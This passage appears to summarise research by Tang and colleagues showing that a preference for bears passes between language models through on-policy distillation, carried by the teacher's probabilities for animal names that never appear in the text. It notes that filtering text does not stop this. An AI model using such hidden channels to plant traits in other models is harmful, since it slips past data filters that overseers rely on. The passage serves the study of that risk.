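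Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. Much of the signal came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, even though no animal names appeared in the text. Removing those names from the loss stopped almost all of the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Filtering the text is therefore not enough for teams that merge specialists by on-policy distillation, because the student also learns from words that had a high probability under the teacher but never appeared.
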